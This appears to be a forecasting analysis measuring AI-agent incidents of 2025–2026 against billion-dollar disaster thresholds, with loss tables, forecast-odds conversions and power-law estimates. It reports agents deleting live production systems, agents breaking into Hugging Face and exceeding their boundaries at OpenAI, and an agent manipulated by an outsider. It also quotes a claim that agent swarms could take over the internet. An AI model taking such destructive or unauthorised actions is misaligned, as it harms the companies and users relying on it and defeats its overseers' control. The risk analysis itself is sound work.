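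## How close the largest incidents came to the thresholds

The largest loss that AI agents clearly caused by their own actions was probably about $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion used in the most common disaster threshold. Some events with a possible link to AI cost far more, up to several billion dollars, but the companies and agencies involved deny that AI caused them.

The table lists the main incidents, including two from November 2026: an outage of Microsoft's email and workplace services, and a failure in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) network that stopped flights from taking off across the United States. Nobody has published a loss for Kiro, PocketOS, Hugging Face or Amazon's lost orders, so those figures are estimates based on guesses about staff time, customers or sales.

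| Incident | Loss | AI's part | Gap to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, December 2025 | about $20,000 | agent deleted a live system, Amazon blames access settings | 4.7 |
| Accounting agent, reported 2026 | about $50,000, plus disruption | agent's own error | 4.3 |
| Grok and Bankr, May 2026 | $30,000 net to $200,000 on paper | outsider manipulated the agent | 4.5 to 3.7 |
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | $40,000 as sold to $442,000 on paper | agent's own error | 4.4 to 3.4 |
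| PocketOS, April 2026 | $30,000 to $7 million | agent gave the order, three other failures made it worse | 4.5 to 2.2 |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | $540,000 to $1.8 million | agents broke in | 3.3 to 2.7 |
| Moonwell, February 2026 | $1.78 million, plus borrowers' losses | model helped write code that a person submitted | 2.7 |
| Amazon, 2 March 2026 | $360,000 to $6 million | AI tool gave bad advice that an engineer followed | 3.4 to 2.2 |
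| Step Finance, January 2026 | $35 million to $40 million | no confirmed agent | 1.5 to 1.4 |
| Amazon, 5 March 2026 | $19 million to $315 million | Amazon denies any | 1.7 to 0.5 |
| FAA ground stop, November 2026 | $345 million to $1.9 billion | FAA found no evidence of any | 0.5 to −0.3 |
| Microsoft and other outages, November 2026 | over $6 billion | Microsoft denies any in its own outage | below −0.7 |

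The case for blaming an AI gets weaker as the losses get larger. This may be because few companies have yet let an agent act on anything worth $100 million without a person in between. It may also be because a company with that much at stake controls the investigation and has lawyers to help word the findings. Both explanations are probably partly true.

### The November outages

Estimates of the ground stop's cost depend heavily on whose losses are counted. *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* (Vasile, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein of $345 million or more for the four largest American airlines. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated passengers' losses at more than $1.9 billion over four days, according to *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion* (Mathews, 2026). That figure excludes the delays and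 cancellations that happen on a usual day, and much of it is the value of people's time rather than money they spent. The American transportation secretary put the cost to the economy at "billions of dollars", according to *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost ‘Billions of Dollars,’ Duffy Says* (Claims Journal, 2026).

The airlines' losses alone fall short of the threshold, but the passengers' losses alone exceed it. Together they total about $2.2 billion, though that sum may count refunds for abandoned trips twice. The same consultancy estimates that the Microsoft outage and other recent outages cost the United States more than $6 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026).

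Either event would have crossed the $1 billion line if an AI had caused it, but the official accounts give ordinary technical causes for both. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect it had introduced in July. The defect surfaced when extra traffic arrived while about 14% of server capacity was offline. A containment mechanism then failed, but no email was lost, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). At the FAA, old telecommunications equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites investigators identified. The agency's head said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related".

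Microsoft also flatly denied that AI was involved, calling the outage "not related to cyber or AI / agents" in a statement quoted by Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue*. There is some reason to doubt this. The company's chief executive claimed in April 2025 that AI was writing as much as 30% of its code, according to Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt*. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Microsoft also sells coding agents and plans to use more of them to diagnose future outages. But even if a model wrote the faulty code, an engineer presumably approved it, and Manifold's $1 billion market excludes ordinary software bugs.

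*Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a different claim, made by the *Washington Sun*. Sources at banks and the National Security Agency reportedly told Congress that AI models had found so many flaws that organisations were installing too many security fixes at once. Something similar happened in October, when researchers' AI systems helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language used to build websites. According to IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?*, American officials urged organisations to install the fixes or take their systems offline.

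The headline overstates this theory. The models found flaws, as their users wanted, and people decided how quickly to install the fixes. The theory may explain the trouble at the banks, but the FAA's problem appears to involve a router, and Microsoft's account doesn't mention a hurried patch in November.

### A strict reading and a loose one

Under a strict reading, an event counts only if the agent itself took the damaging action, and only realised losses count. The worst such incident with a reasonably firm estimate is the break-in at Hugging Face, estimated at about $1 million including staff time, which leaves a gap of 3.0. PocketOS would overtake it if the highest estimate of $7 million were right, narrowing the gap to 2.2. If only published losses count, the worst incident is the accounting agent's $50,000 cloud bill, with a gap of 4.3.

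One unconfirmed report would change the strict answer. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, claims that OpenAI is spending $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of data after alerting more than 100 organisations to unauthorised agent activity. A month of searching would cost $15 million, which is 1.8 orders of magnitude below $1 billion, and the total would take 2,000 days to reach $1 billion. The search would also cover many incidents, so under a rule that counts single events, the cost would have to be divided among them.

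California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). The case may eventually produce a better figure for the damage, because it could force someone to state the clean-up cost under oath. A penalty would not itself count as damage from the attack.

A loose reading counts any event with a plausible link to AI and uses the highest defensible figure. On that reading, the largest event that certainly stayed below the threshold is Amazon's outage of 5 March, with $315 million in lost orders and a gap of 0.5. Including crimes committed with AI tools narrows the gap to 0.2. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) attributes more than $600 million of thefts to groups that used AI, but that sum covers several separate thefts, and the AI did what its users wanted.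 If hurried fixes for flaws found by AI also count, the November outages put the total over the threshold.

A commenter on *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasts, asked about the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology shares when the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular. That effect would be about 1,000 times the threshold if it counted, but most of the forecast questions exclude it.

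The estimate therefore ranges from about three orders of magnitude below the threshold to above it, depending mostly on whether AI caused the events at all. Counting Amazon's 5 March outage as caused by AI shifts the estimate by 2.5 orders of magnitude, and counting the November outages shifts it by about 3.8. Using the paper loss for Lobstar Wilde shifts that incident by only 1.0, and dividing the blame for PocketOS among four failures shifts that one by 0.6. An independent investigation of the largest outages would therefore help more than better accounting.

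### Deaths

Accounts of the agent mishaps in the table describe lost money, data and working time, but no deaths. A coding, computer-use or payment agent could still have contributed to a death. If an agent deleted a pharmacy's records and a patient then took the wrong dose, for example, the doctors might never learn about the deletion.

An incident that killed one person would change the ranking. Manifold's $1 billion market counts each death as $10 million, so the incident's gap to that threshold would be 2.0, smaller than the Hugging Face attack's. Its gap to the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 50 deaths would be 1.7.

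Most people who worry about deaths from AI have in mind systems other than the agents in these incidents. The qualifying examples in Manifold's market are the crash of an aircraft flown by an AI, a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves, and a strike by AI-led military hardware that its operators didn't intend. The second example seems to conflict with the market's rule about single events, since 100 suicides would almost certainly happen on different days.

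Analysts have good reasons for keeping these deaths apart from agent mishaps:

- A chatbot that only produces text can't act, so a person's decision always comes between the conversation and the death. Attribution then depends on how likely the death was without the chatbot, which is very hard to know about one person.
- Driving software does act, but it has a natural comparison. Regulators can set its crashes per mile against those of human drivers, so a death counts towards a rate, and a car that kills people may still be safer than the alternative.
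- Military software may kill people because its user wanted them dead. Only unintended deaths are mishaps, and armies seldom publish enough for outsiders to tell which deaths were unintended.

The categories may not stay separate, because coding agents increasingly write the software inside other machines. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute ranked transport accidents as a less likely cause of a major AI disaster than errors in critical infrastructure.

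On the loosest reading, which counts the 737 MAX's MCAS software as AI, the threshold of 100 deaths was passed in 2018, before the current kind of agent existed. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) prints a few rows from MIT's AI Incident Tracker, including a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew and has a physical harm rating of 4. This is almost certainly the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people and was the first of the two 737 MAX crashes linked to MCAS. Manifold's exclusion of traditional software would rule it out.

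### What three years without a disaster rule out

On the strict reading, no agent caused a billion-dollar loss from 2024 to 2026, but three years is too short a period to show that such losses are very rare.

Suppose these events happen independently at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in three years is e^(−3λ). The highest rate that is still compatible with the record at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

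e^(−3λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / 3 ≈ 1.0

Three years without a billion-dollar event are therefore only just compatible with a true rate of one a year, but they also fit a rate of one a century. The chance of at least one such event in the five years to the end of 2031 would be 99% at the first rate and 5% at the second.

The limit is even weaker if agent use has been growing, because the early years provide little evidence about the risk at today's level of use. If use quadrupled every year, the three years would amount to only 1 + 1/4 + 1/16, or about 1.3, years of experience at the latest year's level, and the upper limit would rise to about 2.3 events a year. If an agent turned out to have caused one of the November outages, the record would contain one event, and the limit at constant use would be about 1.6 a year.

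The tracker data also raise the question of whether any incident has already passed the threshold. In a June 2026 export, Giudici and colleagues count 1,498 incidents, of which 1,166 are rated 1 for direct financial harm and ten are rated 5, the top rating. If the tracker uses the money bands described earlier, a 5 means a loss of at least $10 billion, ten times the threshold.

Few of those ten are likely to be agent mishaps. The export covers many kinds of automated system and goes back to at least 2015, and its largest category is malicious actors, with 567 incidents. MIT also reports that systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Some ratings may also be wrong. If the language model that assigns them mistakenly gave a 5 to one incident in 150, that alone would produce ten. Still, confirming that no AI incident has ever cost $1 billion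 would require checking all ten by hand.

### Forecasts as yearly odds

A forecast of 80% by 2032 is hard to compare with the record until we convert it into a chance for each year. The forecast for Metaculus's lower threshold was 80% in about October 2025, and the question runs to the end of 2031, which left about 6.2 years. Forecasters therefore gave a 20% chance of no event in that time. If the risk is constant and q is the chance of getting through one year without an event, then

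q^6.2 = 0.20, so q = 0.20^(1/6.2) ≈ 0.77

The forecast implies a 23% chance of at least one event in any one year. The table gives the corresponding chance for other forecasts. The institute's 15% is the rough product calculated earlier.

| Forecast | Chance of an event | Years covered | Chance of no event in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, lower line | 80% | 6.2 | 77% |
| Metaculus, higher line | 40% | 6.2 | 92% |
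| Manifold, $1 billion market, by end of 2026 | 25% | 1.2 | 78% |
| Manifold, $1 billion market, by end of 2030 | 71% | 5.2 | 79% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, by 2031 | about 15% | about 5 | 97% |

The two Manifold dates give almost the same yearly odds, so bettors seem to have treated the risk as roughly constant. Their odds closely match Metaculus's. The institute's experts, judging a damage threshold 100 times higher, estimated a yearly risk of only about 3%.

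If the Metaculus forecasters were right about the yearly risk, three years without an event would happen 46% of the time, so such a record is only mild evidence against them. Forecasters who assumed a constant risk and saw no event should have lowered their 80% forecast to about 73% by December 2026, because less time was left.

But forecasters may well expect the risk to rise as people give agents more access. If the risk doubled every year, the same 80% forecast would imply a chance of about 2% in the first 12 months and about 56% in the last 12. The quiet year after October 2025 would then be almost no evidence for or against the forecast.

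### How much rarer a loss a thousand times larger would be

The record contains no clear billion-dollar agent mishap, but the smaller ones can help us estimate how likely one is if we know how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Many kinds of loss roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−a), where a is the exponent. A loss 1,000 times larger is then 1,000^a times rarer. A low exponent means a heavy tail, in which enormous losses are uncommon but not negligible.

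In 2010, Maillart and Sornette found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data was lost in a breach, so a loss 1,000 times larger is about 126 times rarer (1,000^0.7). The exponent for dollar losses would be higher, and the tail thinner, if doubling the number of people affected less than doubled the cost.

A rate of one agent-caused loss of at least $1 million a year roughly fits 2026 on the strict reading. The table shows what that rate would imply for losses of at least $1 billion. The last column gives the number of million-dollar losses a year needed to match the yearly risk in Metaculus's forecast.

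| Exponent | How much rarer a $1 billion loss is | Chance of one within five years | Million-dollar losses a year needed to match Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times | 15% | 8 |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 4% | 33 |
| 1.0 | 1,000 times | 0.5% | 260 |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times | 0.02% | about 8,200 |

With the exponent from data breaches, the chance of a billion-dollar agent mishap by the end of 2031 is about 4%. That is far below the 80% forecast on Metaculus, but that question also covers deaths and every other kind of AI malfunction. In the table, moving the exponent from 0.5 to 1.0 changes the estimate by a factor of about 30, and nobody has measured the exponent for agents.

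Metaculus's two forecasts also imply a tail exponent. They correspond to about 0.26 events a year at the lower threshold and 0.08 at the higher one, a ratio of 3.2. The exponent would be 0.22 if events met the thresholds through financial losses, where the thresholds differ by a factor of 200, and 0.5 if they met them through deaths, where the factor is ten. Both exponents imply a heavier tail than the one for data breaches, which supports the suspicion that the forecast for the higher threshold is too high.

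A power law also gives the gap a direct meaning for the future. When a new loss breaks the record, the chance that it goes all the way past the threshold is

10^(−a × gap)

With an exponent of 0.7 and the strict gap of 3.0, that chance is 0.8%. Counting Amazon's 5 March outage, at $315 million, narrows the gap to 0.5 and raises the chance to 45%. The dispute over the outage's cause therefore affects predictions more than it affects the historical record.

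The power law must stop holding above some loss size, because a loss can't exceed the value of what the agent can reach. A billion-dollar deletion requires a system worth that much and permissions loose enough for an agent to destroy it.

### Missing losses and growing use

A billion-dollar loss would be hard to hide, since a listed company would have to tell its investors, but a $3 million loss is much easier to keep quiet. Unreported losses therefore do little to weaken the finding that no agent has crossed the billion-dollar threshold, but they could badly distort the extrapolation from smaller losses.

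The Cloud Security Alliance's survey gives an idea of the possible error. If only 0.7% of the roughly 4,600 large companies estimated from it lost $1 million or more in a year, there would be about 33 such losses. The public record can't rule out that many, and they would be enough to match Metaculus's yearly risk at an exponent of 0.7.

Some losses may soon become even harder to see. In November 2026 banks including JPMorgan Chase, Citi and Ally warned that customers could be liable for mistakes by AI agents with access to their accounts, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026). Target now treats purchases by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer. If these terms hold up under consumer protection law, the losses will fall on thousands of individuals who have little reason to report them. The warnings also suggest that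 banks expect many more people to let agents handle their money.

More capable agents would also undermine the extrapolation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at Hugging Face "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). A loss of $200 billion is 5.3 orders of magnitude larger than one of about $1 million. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.7, only about one record-breaking loss in 5,000 would exceed the previous record by that much.

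Amodei expects future agents to be able to do things that past agents couldn't, so his argument doesn't depend on how often past agents caused losses. If he is right, past losses come from a different distribution, and the gap measured in 2026 is weak evidence about 2027. He claims that a swarm could take over the internet, but he doesn't say how likely that is to happen. If nothing happens in his window, March to September 2027, he could still have been right about the capability, because a swarm that never tried would cause no loss to measure.
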